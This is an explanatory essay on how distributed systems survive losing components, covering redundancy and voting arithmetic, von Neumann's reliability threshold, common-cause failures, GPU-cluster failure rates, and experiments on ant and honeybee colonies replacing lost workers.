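# How large distributed systems survive the loss of their parts

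## How redundancy works and what limits it

A distributed system is a set of separate components that do a job together. Ant colonies are distributed systems, and so are robot swarms, telephone networks, data centres and groups of AI programs that share a task. Their components fail all the time. Workers die, motors seize and disks wear out. Many of these systems keep working, but a few stop completely after a loss that looked small. The outcome depends on how many components the system can spare, whether they fail separately or together, and what a component does after it fails. Engineers have worked on these questions since computers used vacuum tubes, and most of the calculations are short.

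A component is one replaceable member of the system, such as a worker ant, a server or a chip. Its boundary is partly a matter of choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a glossary for engineers, treats each component as a system with components of its own, down to the level where inner structure stops mattering. Redundancy means having more components able to do a job than the job needs. Some of it is accidental, since it is hard to build anything with no redundancy. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system, like the only road onto an island, even if the island itself has many roads.

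A system is robust if it keeps working while damaged, as an aircraft does when it flies on with one engine out. It is resilient if it recovers after damage has interrupted its function, as a city does when its power returns two days after a storm. Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction for teams of robots in *Beyond Robustness*. They associate robustness with costly spare capacity and with disturbances the designer foresaw, and resilience with overcoming adversity, often by rearranging the robots to give the team a new ability. Usage varies, though, and Avižienis and colleagues list resilience as a synonym for fault tolerance.

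### What a failed component does

In a crash failure, a component stops and does nothing more, like a light bulb that burns out. Crashes are the simplest failures to handle, because a stopped component is fairly easy to notice and sends no false information to the rest of the system.

In a partial failure, a component loses some of its functions but keeps performing the others. A supermarket till that scans goods but cannot take payment does more harm than a closed one, because shoppers keep queueing at it. Hardware that still works, but slowly, causes the same problem in large computers. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on how the chips in an AI training cluster exchange data, describes these "gray failures" as harder to deal with than complete stoppages because they can persist through thousands of training steps and delay every one.

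A Byzantine failure is arbitrary behaviour, including wrong or contradictory messages, whether because of a fault or on purpose. For example, if the four clock faces on a church tower show different times, two people who plan to meet may each trust the face they can see and miss each other. Avižienis and colleagues use the term only for inconsistent failures like this, which look different to different users, but many engineers use it for any component that could behave in any way.

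The number of copies a system needs depends on the type of failure it must survive. Two copies are enough to survive one crash, if the remaining copy can do the whole job. Outvoting one wrong answer takes three copies, and reaching agreement when a faulty member sends different messages to different partners can take more than three. Avižienis and colleagues point out that always assuming the worst case requires extra copies and more complicated machinery, and that this machinery can also fail, in some cases often enough to leave the system less dependable than before.

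### Spare copies

Suppose that each component fails with probability $p$ over some period, say a year, and that $N$ of them stand in parallel, so that any one can do the whole job. The system then fails only if all $N$ fail. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = p^N$$

With $p = 0.1$, one component fails 10% of the time, two fail together 1% of the time, and three fail together 0.1% of the time. Each additional copy costs about as much as the last and divides the risk by ten. The copies need not be equally reliable. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, gives the general rule, which is to multiply the components' individual probabilities of failure.

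Most systems need more than one working component. An ant colony cannot live on one worker. A k-out-of-N system works as long as at least $k$ of its $N$ components work, so it fails when more than $N-k$ of them fail. To get the probability, take each fatal number of failures $j$, count the ways of choosing which $j$ components fail, and add up:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{j=N-k+1}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j}$$

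The number of components in a system is a poor guide to its safety unless one also knows how many it can lose. A system of ten components, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, fails about 0.015% of the time if it needs five of them, because six must fail first. If it needs nine, two failures are enough, and it fails about 26% of the time, roughly 1,800 times as often with identical hardware. Course notes from Auburn University give a milder example, in which four units, each 95% reliable, fail as a group about 0.0006% of the time if one working unit is enough and about 0.05% of the time if the job needs two.

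### Voting, and von Neumann's threshold

Parallel copies help only if something can tell which copies still work. When a failed component gives a wrong answer instead of no answer, the simplest remedy is to run three copies and take the answer that at least two of them give. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.1$ this comes to 0.028, so voting among three components cuts the error from 10% to 2.8%. Three copies protect better against crashes, where they cut the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1%. Five voters bring the error to about 0.9%, and it falls roughly exponentially as more are added. Voting helps only when each component is right more than half the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

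All this takes for granted a voter that never errs. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, dropped that assumption. He gave the voting device its own probability of error $\varepsilon$. If the three inputs are wrong with probability $\eta$ each, the output is wrong with probability

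$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If the inputs are wrong 10% of the time and the voter is wrong 1% of the time, the result is wrong 3.7% of the time. If the voter is also wrong 10% of the time, the result is wrong 12% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy without a vote (10%). The last device in the chain is a single point of failure, and von Neumann noted that the whole system can be no more reliable than that device.

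A long computation passes through many such stages, each taking its inputs from the one before. Von Neumann applied the formula repeatedly to find where the error settles. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, the error drifts towards one half whatever its starting point, and the output ends up no better than a coin toss. If $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth and the error starts below one half, it settles a little above $\varepsilon$. With devices that err 8% of the time, it settles at around 10%. Copies and votes can therefore hold error in check indefinitely only when $\varepsilon$ is below the threshold of one sixth, and adding more of them does not change that limit.

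Even in the most favourable arrangement, devices must err less than one sixth of the time. For a construction that provably works on any network, von Neumann needed devices that err less than 0.73% of the time. This construction roughly triples the hardware for each further step in the longest chain of operations, so ten steps would multiply it by about 59,000. He called the procedure impractical and developed a better one, multiplexing, which sends each signal along a bundle of many lines. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and no if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage brings the bundle closer to having all its lines active or all inactive.

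Von Neumann's scheme replaces each line with a bundle of lines, and it works only if the devices err less than 1.07% of the time. He estimated that if they err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in two or three out of ten billion. The scheme still needs an enormous amount of hardware. A machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 copies of every line to run eight hours between errors, though making the bundles a quarter larger would make it about 1,600 times more reliable.

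These percentages apply to particular constructions. According to *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (2010), later researchers found the exact thresholds for circuits that don't reuse intermediate results, when every device has an odd number of inputs. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the alternation of computing stages with correcting stages as the hallmark of von Neumann's method and also finds it in the later proofs.

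The restoring stage splits each line into three and then takes votes in groups of three. If the three branches of one line went to the same vote, they would always agree, right or wrong, and the vote would correct nothing. Von Neumann therefore had to scramble the lines before every vote to make the inputs independent. This need for independence also matters well outside computing.

### Failures with a shared cause

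Redundant parts often do not fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables many components at once. For example, a flood can disable three pumps in the same basement, and one input can stop three servers that run the same faulty software. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that this can undo the effect of redundancy. They credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

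The simplest way to put shared causes into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It assigns a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. When the common cause occurs, as the software firm PTC's *Beta Factor Model* page spells out, every component in the group fails at the same moment. A parallel system then fails in either of two ways, by the common cause or by $N$ separate failures:

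$$P_{\text{fail}} = \beta p + (1 - \beta p)\,[(1-\beta)p]^N$$

Let $p = 0.1$ as before, and let a tenth of failures have a common cause, so $\beta = 0.1$. The common cause occurs with probability 0.01, and all three copies fail separately with probability $0.09^3$, or about 0.0007. The chance of losing all three is therefore about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% when all failures were independent. Adding seven more copies lowers it to 1.0%, and further copies cannot lower it below that because $\beta p$ does not depend on $N$. In effect, the common cause is one more component that every copy depends on and that has no spare.

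The same correction, applied to the ten components from before, gives this:

| Components needed, out of ten | System fails, all failures independent | System fails, a tenth of failures from a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 9 | 26% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

The common cause increases the risk of failure most, relative to the independent calculation, in systems with the most spare parts. A system that needs five of its ten parts fails nearly seventy times as often as that calculation predicts. At the bottom of the table, the common cause slightly reduces the risk, because a system that cannot survive two failures fails less often when its parts tend to fail on the same days. A very small predicted risk for a highly redundant system therefore depends mainly on the assumption that parts fail independently,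 and that assumption deserves more scrutiny than the arithmetic.

Money is therefore also soon better spent on reducing $\beta$ than on increasing $N$. With three copies, halving the share of common-cause failures cuts the risk from 1.1% to about 0.6%, far more than those seven extra copies achieve. How to halve it depends on what the copies share, which may be a design, a power supply, a maintenance crew or a room. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against hardware wearing out, assuming that the copies wear out independently. They want copies designed and built separately by different people as a defence against reproducible design mistakes.

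The model is crude because real causes often disable only part of a group, which more detailed models take into account. The value of $\beta$ is also hard to estimate, because the events that would reveal it are rare. Still, many outages do disable every copy of a service at once, and the floor at $\beta p$ represents that kind of failure.

### Larger systems fail more often

Adding components also adds things that can break. Suppose that each component fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, so that it works for $1/\lambda$ on average before failing. It survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and all $N$ survive to time $t$ with probability $(e^{-\lambda t})^N = e^{-N\lambda t}$. The group therefore behaves like a single component with failure rate $N\lambda$, and the average wait for its first failure is

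$$\frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

Doubling the number of components halves the average time until the first failure. If each component lasts five years on average, the first failure among 100,000 of them comes after about 26 minutes. *MCCL* gives a similar estimate, less than half an hour, for the network links of a cluster with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training).

The derivation again assumes independence, and it also assumes a constant failure rate. NIST, the US standards institute, considers a constant rate a fair description of most equipment for most of its life, after early defects have appeared and before it starts to wear out. Measurements on large computers support the rule, with some scatter. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study from Meta, followed two clusters for eleven months and found that the time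 to failure shrank in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs, most consistently for jobs on 32 GPUs or more. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. Exact inverse proportion would have given 8.9 hours.

The researchers projected one failure every 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and every 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, for 131,072. Those projections are more optimistic than the 7.9-hour measurement, which would scale to one failure every half hour at 16,384 GPUs. Part of the difficulty is that failure rates change over time; on one of the clusters, the rate varied sevenfold within the year. How the time between failures changes with the number of GPUs is better established than its exact length at any given size. Newer hardware shows a similar pattern, however. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a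 504-GPU cluster, or about one every three days. Scaled up to 100,000 GPUs, that is one every 23 minutes.

Whether this matters depends on how many spare components the system has. A job that needs every chip stops at the first failure until somebody restarts it, while an ant colony can lose an ant and keep working. If the proportion of spares stays the same, a larger system has more failures but also more spares to cover them, so size can make it either more or less reliable. With $p = 0.1$, a system that needs 8 of its 10 components fails 7% of the time, and one that needs 80 of its 100 fails about 0.08% of the time. But a system that needs 19 of 20 fails 61% of the time, and one that needs 95 of 100 fails 94% of the time. On average 90% of the components are working, and the larger the system, the closer the working share stays to that average. A large system is therefore very safe if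 it needs clearly less than 90% of its components, and almost sure to be down if it needs clearly more.

### Why repair speed matters

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, but in a system with repair it depends on how quickly someone or something mends the damage. If a component works for a time $m$ on average and then takes a time $r$ to repair or replace, the share of time that it spends broken is

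$$p = \frac{r}{m + r}$$

A component that fails every 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to repair is down about 1% of the time. Two such components, if they fail and are repaired independently, are down together about 0.01% of the time. If repair takes one hour instead, that second figure falls to 0.0001%. Repairing ten times as fast therefore cuts downtime a hundredfold with two copies, and would cut it a thousandfold with three, because a redundant system fails only if the remaining copies break before the first is repaired, and a shorter repair leaves less time for that. The gain is smaller for failures with a common cause, which take down all the copies at once. Downtime from these failures is simply proportional to repair time, so repairing ten times as fast reduces it only tenfold.

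Repair speed also determines how many spares a large system needs. Among the 100,000 components with a five-year life, one breaks every 26 minutes. About 55 are broken at any moment if each repair takes a day, but only two or three if it takes an hour. Even when replacements are immediately available, a job that needs every component and takes 13 minutes to restart after each failure makes progress at most two-thirds of the time. This is why the Meta researchers conclude that failure detection and recovery must get faster as clusters grow.

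Without repair, redundancy only delays failure. Gács (1986) notes that information stored anywhere in an unreliable machine decays, so the machine has to keep restoring it. A system that hides its failures well is especially at risk. In masking, the surviving copies cover for the lost ones without the user noticing. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this can conceal a steady and eventually fatal loss of spares, so they advise combining masking with detection, even while everything appears to work.

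Failure detection is also imperfect. If a main unit and its standby each fail 1% of the time and switching between them is perfect, the pair fails 0.01% of the time. If the switch misses one failure in twenty, the pair fails 0.06% of the time, mostly because of those missed failures. Automatic recovery can also do damage if it restarts a component without fixing the fault. On one of Meta's clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed because of a faulty machine, and the scheduler put it back in the queue 35 times. Because the job had high priority, its restarts pushed other people's work off the cluster 548 times.

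## Ant colonies that lose workers

No ant in a colony, including the queen, assigns jobs or appoints replacements for dead workers. Each worker reacts to what it smells, touches and meets, and the division of work results from thousands of these reactions. Biologists have tested how well such a system makes up for losses by removing chosen workers from colonies and watching the rest. Some colonies filled the gap within days, but others let the work lapse even though they had plenty of healthy adults left.

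### How a colony allocates work

The usual explanation starts from response thresholds. An ant's threshold for a task is the strength that a signal must reach before the ant is likely to act on it. Hungry larvae, for example, give off a signal that grows the longer they go unfed. An ant with a low threshold feeds them early, and an ant with a high threshold waits until the signal is strong. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, give the probability that an ant with threshold $\theta$ takes up a task with signal strength $s$ as

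$$T = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \theta^2}$$

This is one half when the signal equals the threshold. The signal itself grows at a steady rate $\delta$ and shrinks as ants do the work:

$$\text{change in } s \text{ per unit of time} = \delta - \alpha \times (\text{share of the colony doing the task})$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how effective the work is. Suppose a colony's nurses have a threshold of 10 and its idle ants a threshold of 50. While the nurses hold the signal near 10, an idle ant has only a 4% chance of joining in at each opportunity. If the colony loses its nurses, nobody feeds the larvae, so the signal climbs. An idle ant has a 26% chance of starting to feed them when the signal reaches 30, and a 50% chance when it reaches 50. Once enough idle ants are feeding, the signal stops climbing, but it settles well above 10 because these ants seldom respond to a weak one. The colony again does as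 much feeding as before, but the larvae stay hungrier.

In the model, an ant drops its task after a while and chooses again, so it can switch jobs. Practice lowers its threshold for a task and lack of practice raises it, so a stand-in can gradually become a specialist. With the values that Theraulaz and colleagues use in their examples ($\delta = 1$, $\alpha = 3$), a third of the colony must be working on a task to hold its signal steady. If fewer ants than that would ever take up the task, the backlog would grow without limit.

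Ants also respond to meetings with each other. In some species, an ant that keeps meeting successful foragers is more likely to go out itself. In other species, including honeybees, contact with foragers keeps younger workers at home, so young honeybees start foraging early when the older ones disappear. Losing foragers makes these meetings rarer, which reduces foraging in the first group and draws in new foragers in the second.

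The entomologist E. O. Wilson changed the mix of large and small workers in colonies of *Pheidole* ants. When small workers became scarce, the large ones, which normally serve as soldiers, switched to the small workers' tasks (University of Oslo lecture slides, 2021). Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) showed that a model with fixed thresholds reproduces Wilson's observations.

Response thresholds do not fully explain how colonies divide work. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) tracked 120 small colonies of the clonal raider ant, controlling the ants' genes, ages and sizes. In a model where ants differed only in their thresholds, every mixture of ants did the same average amount of work, because the demand was the same. But in the real colonies the average differed. Colonies of one genotype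 spent more time at the nest than colonies of another, as did colonies of young ants compared with colonies of old ones. The model matched all the results only after the researchers let ants differ in how efficiently they worked and larvae in how much care they needed. An ant that takes over a lost worker's job may therefore do it less well.

### An experiment on idle workers

In most social insects, at least half the workers are inactive at any one time. According to the reserve-worker hypothesis, these inactive workers are spare labour for when work increases or other workers die. Earlier experiments that removed workers gave the hypothesis little support, because the ants or bees that replaced them were usually already doing some of the same work and then did more of it.

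Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?*, tested the hypothesis on 20 colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a small ant, from a pine forest in Arizona. The colonies held 1,307 workers, about 65 each. The researchers painted every worker with its own colour code and filmed each colony for five minutes on three consecutive days. For every second of film, they noted whether each ant was active (foraging, building, tending brood, grooming or feeding), wandering around the nest, or motionless. The average ant was active 17% of the time and motionless 61% of the time.

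They then removed a fifth of the workers from each colony and filmed again about one and two weeks later. In five colonies they took the most active ants, in nine the most inactive, and in six a random selection.

| Ants removed | Colonies | Colony average before removal | Average of the removed ants | Survivors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active 20% | 5 | 18% of time active | 42% active | No significant change in activity or inactivity |
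| Most inactive 20% | 9 | 64% of time inactive | 75% inactive | Inactivity fell and stayed lower |
| Random 20% | 6 | 17% active, 63% inactive | 20% active, 57% inactive | No significant change in either average |

After the busiest ants were removed, others became about as busy within a week. Before the removal, the most active fifth were mainly nurses and foragers. Two weeks after it, the most active fifth of the survivors were mainly ants that had earlier been idle or wandering, and they divided their time among tasks much as the removed ants had. When the idlest ants were removed, the survivors did not become idler to replace them, even after two weeks. Charbonneau and colleagues conclude that colonies have a mechanism for restoring the number of active workers but not the reserve of idle ones.

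Their measure, however, is the average activity of the remaining ants, and a fifth of the ants were missing. If the survivors had not changed their behaviour, their average would have fallen from 18% to about 12%, and the colony's total work by nearly half. With the average back at 18%, a colony with four fifths of its ants does four fifths of its former work. On these rough figures, the colonies made up a little over half of the lost work. To make up all of it, the survivors would have needed to be active about 22.5% of the time. Fewer adults need less grooming and food, so a colony may not need its full former total. But the removal left the same number of larvae depending on fewer workers.

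The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that activity fully recovered. This group had only five colonies, with 15 minutes of film for each period, and a moderate shortfall could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

The change in who did the work is also weaker evidence of a response to the loss than it appears. Idle and wandering ants made up nearly three quarters of the workers before the removal. With most of the busiest nurses and foragers gone, they would have made up most of the busiest survivors even if they had not responded to the loss. Stronger evidence is that these ants became about as active as the ones they replaced. In the colonies that lost random workers, the most active fifth became less active.

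Another difficulty is that an ant's activity before the removal did not predict its activity two weeks later in any of the three groups. If activity varies this much anyway, some of the ants that ranked busiest in three short films just happened to be busy then, and the colony average could return to normal without any response to the loss. Charbonneau and colleagues reject chance as the explanation because it should also have replaced the idle ants that were removed. But in their data inactivity was more persistent than activity, so chance should replace idle ants more slowly. In the researchers' favour, earlier studies found that workers keep their activity rank for weeks. The experiment gives good evidence that idle ants can work and some evidence that they step in after a loss, but it does not establish that the colony recovers fully.

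### Why a reserve might help

A reserve may be useful even if no ant dies. In *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies* (2016), Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues simulated 75 workers wandering over a grid of 2,500 cells. Tasks appeared at random, each with a signal strength of just over 5 that rose by one at every step until an ant dealt with the task. An ant that completed a task was too exhausted to move until it recovered. In one version, every ant had a response threshold of 5, so all of them responded to a new task at once. In the other, thresholds varied around an average of 5, so about half the ants ignored new tasks and stayed rested.

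The colonies with equal thresholds always got more done than those with varied thresholds, but they died sooner. A colony counted as dead if a single step passed without any ant completing a task. Ants that all respond to the same signal tend to tire at the same time, which makes fatigue a common-cause failure. With varied thresholds, some ants are still fresh when the most responsive ones are exhausted. When ants could recover by the next step, both kinds of colony lasted equally long.

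The result depends heavily on the rule for when a colony dies. The rule suits tasks that cannot stop even briefly, such as cleaning termite eggs, which soon die of infection if they aren't cleaned. It is much less suitable for foraging, since most colonies can survive a short break in their food supply.

Hasegawa and colleagues also watched eight real colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. In all eight, the least active tenth of workers tended to do more when the most active tenth did less, after allowing for how busy the rest of the colony was. The average correlation was −0.129, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. They removed no ants, so they could not tell whether one group worked because the other rested. They cite an earlier experiment on the same species in which some of the inactive ants started working after all the active ones were removed.

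### Colonies that leave the gap open

The foragers in a Florida harvester ant colony are its older workers, who collect seeds and insects outside the nest until they die, usually within four weeks. Kwapich and Tschinkel tracked colonies in a Florida forest by marking foragers with fluorescent ink and recapturing them (*Limited flexibility and unusual longevity shape forager allocation*, 2015). A colony had 328 foragers on average and lost about 3.7% of them a day. From May to August, it replaced more than 90% of these losses, so the number of foragers stayed stable.

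In an earlier experiment, the same researchers removed half the foragers from each of several colonies. A week later, no new foragers had appeared, and larvae had died in proportion to the number of foragers removed. The nests still held thousands of stored seeds and many other adult workers, but younger ants did not start foraging early to replace the lost foragers. In the 2015 study, seven colonies recovered to about 98% of their earlier forager numbers, but only after 30 days.

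In the three colonies that did not get their removed foragers back, forager numbers dropped again by about a fifth some 39 days after the removal. Kwapich and Tschinkel suggest that the larvae that had starved would have started foraging around then, since summer-born workers begin at about 43 days old. A colony that recovers from losing workers can therefore run short again later because the larvae those workers would have fed have died.

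Extra larvae did not bring out more foragers either. When the researchers gave three colonies one additional larva per forager, the number of foragers did not change within a week, and the colonies ended up with no more larvae per forager than their untreated neighbours. The colonies did adjust when foragers lived longer. Keeping colonies in small enclosures, away from most outside dangers, raised the share of foragers that survived for 20 days from 27% to 55%. The number of foragers did not grow, because fewer young ants joined them. Surviving foragers apparently hold back new ones, but forager deaths do not make new ones start sooner.

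Colonies can therefore replace foragers only so fast. Once deaths exceeded about 4% of the original foragers a day, half the colonies lost between 20% and 40% of their foragers over 20 days. Kwapich and Tschinkel argue that this limit may protect the colony. A harvester ant that starts foraging does not go back to nursing, even when the colony has too many foragers, so sending out young ants after every bad week could use up the workers inside the nest. The limit does little harm as long as losses stay within the usual range of 3.0% to 4.9% a day, but larvae starve after a sudden loss of half the foragers.

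Inflexibility can also affect work inside the nest. McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, studied Florida carpenter ants, which carry their brood to the warmest part of the nest. The researchers split each of six colonies into two groups of 200 workers with 50 larvae and 50 pupae, and put each group in a nest kept at 23 °C except for a 27 °C strip at one end. Twice a day they moved the warm strip to the opposite end. Each afternoon for ten days they removed every ant they had seen carrying brood from one group, and an equal number of other ants from the second group.

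In the groups without their carriers, brood transport slowed and then stopped, as early as day 3 in some colonies. By day 10, all six of these groups had had at least one daily session in which no ant moved any brood. When the researchers returned the missing ants, transport resumed the next day, and 92% of the ants that carried brood that day had done so before.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that brood transport is an inflexible task. Their figures suggest that it also had a large but fixed reserve of workers. Only about 6% of workers carried brood in a session on the first day, yet the researchers had to remove 37% on average before transport stopped. In the groups that kept their carriers, a similar share, about 36%, carried brood at least once during the 13 days. The substitutes seem to have come from the third of the colony that sometimes carried brood anyway, while the other two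 thirds did not take up the task.

Theraulaz and colleagues had predicted a different outcome. They simulated 100 workers and removed the 50 specialists in one task. If the specialists were gone long enough, the other workers began to take over the task, and if they were gone longer still, their replacements remained specialists even after the originals returned. Simulation steps do not convert into days, so ten days may have been too short. Alternatively, brood at 23 °C may never give off a signal strong enough to prompt the remaining ants to act. Meetings with nestmates did not help to recruit them. Of the ants that carried brood, 87% had first visited the new warm strip themselves, and contact with a nestmate that had been there made no detectable difference to how soon an ant started carrying.

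### What the idle workers cost

A colony has to raise its idle ants and then keep them alive. Bernadou and Jeanson (2024), in *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups*, put this into a simple model. Take the cost of producing one worker as 1, let $\delta$ now stand for the cost of maintaining an active worker over its life, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of that maintenance cost that an idle worker needs. The costs of the two kinds of worker are then

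$$\text{active} = 1 + \delta, \qquad \text{idle} = 1 + \beta\delta$$

With the model's illustrative values, $\delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an active worker takes 3 units of the colony's budget and an idle one takes 1.4. A colony with half its workers idle would spend about a third of its budget on them. The true share depends mostly on $\beta$, which is hard to measure. Digging leaf-cutter ants use only 15% more energy than idle nestmates. If only energy counted, $\beta$ would be near 0.87, and an idle ant would take about nine tenths as much of the budget as a working one. But active ants also face predators and disease, and the model counts these risks as part of maintenance, which lowers $\beta$.

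Bernadou and Jeanson doubt that insurance is the original reason for idleness. A colony cannot control how good each new worker will be, so it may do best to raise many and let the most capable ones work. In their simulations, this strategy favoured the largest share of idle workers when most workers performed poorly and a few were excellent, a pattern that several field studies report. Idle ants would then be a by-product that can also serve as a reserve. Bernadou and Jeanson describe the evidence for the reserve hypothesis as mixed. For example, when the most active bumblebees were removed before a colony needed more defence or temperature control, idle bees did not start working. Instead, bees that were already active worked harder.

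The by-product explanation fits the finding that *Temnothorax* colonies did not replace their idle ants. If only new births refill the reserve, a colony that loses workers again soon after the first loss will have fewer idle ants to take their place, even though it looks as busy as before. The 2017 experiments did not test this, since each colony lost workers only once.

Charbonneau and colleagues note that larger groups of social insects tend to have a smaller share of inactive workers, and suggest that such groups may need proportionally fewer reserves. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for large systems, as long as workers die independently.

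### Losing the queen

All these recoveries depend on a supply of new workers. Kwapich and Tschinkel estimate that in a harvester ant colony with 3,000 workers at the start of May, more than 4,485 workers become foragers and die in a year. At that rate, the original 3,000 would last about eight months without replacements. The colony survives because its queen keeps laying the fertilised eggs that become workers.

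In species with one queen per colony, the queen is a single point of failure. Her daughters can feed larvae, dig and forage, but in most such species they cannot mate, so any eggs they lay develop into males, which do no work. When Kwapich and Tschinkel kept foragers in the laboratory without a queen, two of the well-fed groups had each raised one male and several larvae after 39 weeks. A colony that loses its queen may go on foraging and tending its remaining brood for months, and can look healthy from outside, but it can no longer replace workers that die, however many idle workers it has.

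The queen can stand in for workers, at least while a colony is new. *Brain Transcriptomic Changes Associated With the Socially Regulated Behavioural Specialisation* describes an experiment on young queens of the black garden ant, each with five larvae. Queens that lost their workers after three days cared for the brood more than queens that still had workers, and as much as queens that had never had any. This helps a new colony survive the loss of its first few workers, but one queen could not do the work of thousands in a large colony.

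Some ant colonies avoid depending on a single queen by keeping several. The clonal raider ants that Ulrich and colleagues tracked have no queens. Every worker can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into new workers, and groups of only about ten can raise young in the laboratory.

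## Honeybee colonies that lose foragers

Unlike harvester ants, honeybees replace lost foragers by sending younger bees out of the hive to forage early. This works well after a single loss. But if foragers keep dying quickly, the same response uses up the bees that raise the next generation and can speed up the colony's collapse.

A worker honeybee normally spends her first two or three weeks as an adult inside the hive, feeding larvae and building comb, and then forages until she dies. Foraging is much more dangerous than working in the hive. *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics* (Khoury, Myerscough and Barron, 2011) cites an estimate that bees survive less than seven days of foraging on average. The age at which a bee starts foraging therefore largely determines how long she lives.

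The age at which a honeybee begins to forage depends on the other bees in the colony. When old foragers feed young bees mouth to mouth, they pass on ethyl oleate, a chemical that delays the start of foraging. Biologists call this social inhibition. When foragers die, the young bees receive less ethyl oleate and start sooner. Unlike harvester ants, honeybees can also switch back, and some foragers return to nursing if a colony has too many foragers and too few nurses.

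### A model with two kinds of bee

Khoury and colleagues put this into two equations. Let $H$ be the number of hive bees, $F$ the number of foragers and $N = H + F$ the size of the whole colony, and measure time in days. Hive bees become foragers at a rate $R$ that depends on the foragers' share of the colony:

$$R = \alpha - \sigma\,\frac{F}{N}$$

The two groups then change as follows:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{LN}{w+N} - RH, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = RH - mF$$

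The first term is the number of new adults per day. The queen lays $L = 2{,}000$ eggs a day, but a small colony cannot raise them all. A colony of $w = 27{,}000$ bees raises half of them, and a smaller colony raises fewer.

The term $RH$ is the number of hive bees that become foragers each day. It appears in both equations because every bee that leaves the hive group joins the foragers. With no foragers, a quarter of the hive bees would switch each day ($\alpha = 0.25$). Social inhibition, with strength $\sigma = 0.75$, lowers the rate $R$ as the foragers' share of the colony grows. The rate reaches zero when a third of the bees are foragers, and above that, foragers return to hive work.

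The last term, $mF$, is the number of foragers that die each day. Khoury and colleagues take 6.5 days as the normal average foraging life, which gives $m = 1/6.5$, or about 0.154. Hive bees do not die in the model.

The stable size of a colony follows from a short calculation. If a colony's size is steady, it equals the number of new adults per day multiplied by the average adult life $T$. Putting the model's first term into that statement and simplifying gives

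$$H + F = LT - w = 2{,}000\,T - 27{,}000$$

A stable colony therefore exists only if the average bee lives more than 13.5 days as an adult. Her adult life is her time in the hive plus $1/m$ days of foraging, and a higher death rate shortens both.

At $m = 0.24$, a forager death rate that Khoury and colleagues use, foragers settle at 23.5% of the colony. Hive bees therefore switch to foraging at a rate of $0.25 - 0.75 \times 0.235$, or about 0.074 a day. The average bee lives about 17.7 days, spending 13.6 in the hive and 4.2 foraging. The colony stabilises at around 6,470 hive bees and 1,990 foragers, with about 480 foragers dying each day and as many new adults replacing them.

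In the other case, $m = 0.40$, foragers make up a fifth of the colony and hive bees become foragers at a rate of 0.10 a day. The average bee now spends ten days in the hive and 2.5 days outside, a total of 12.5 days, which is one day too few to sustain the colony. The colony loses 8% of its bees each day, while new adults add only 7.4% even under the model's best conditions.

The critical death rate, $m = 0.355$, lies between these two cases and corresponds to an average foraging life of 2.8 days. The table gives the equations' results at four death rates.

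| Forager death rate per day | Average foraging life | Average age at first foraging | Stable colony size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | 6.5 days | 18.4 days | 22,800 |
| 0.24 | 4.2 days | 13.6 days | 8,460 |
| 0.355 | 2.8 days | 10.7 days | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 days | 10.0 days | none |

The share of foragers falls only from 26% to 20% down the table, while the colony shrinks to nothing. An observer who checked only that share would notice little wrong.

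A sudden loss is much less dangerous than a lasting one. If the colony in the first row loses half of its 5,900 foragers in one afternoon, recruitment jumps from about 900 bees a day to about 2,300. After two days the colony has roughly four fifths of its usual foragers, and the remaining shortfall disappears more slowly, as new adults emerge. According to Khoury and colleagues, real colonies that lose foragers in experiments also soon restore the ratio of hive bees to foragers, but take longer to recover their size.

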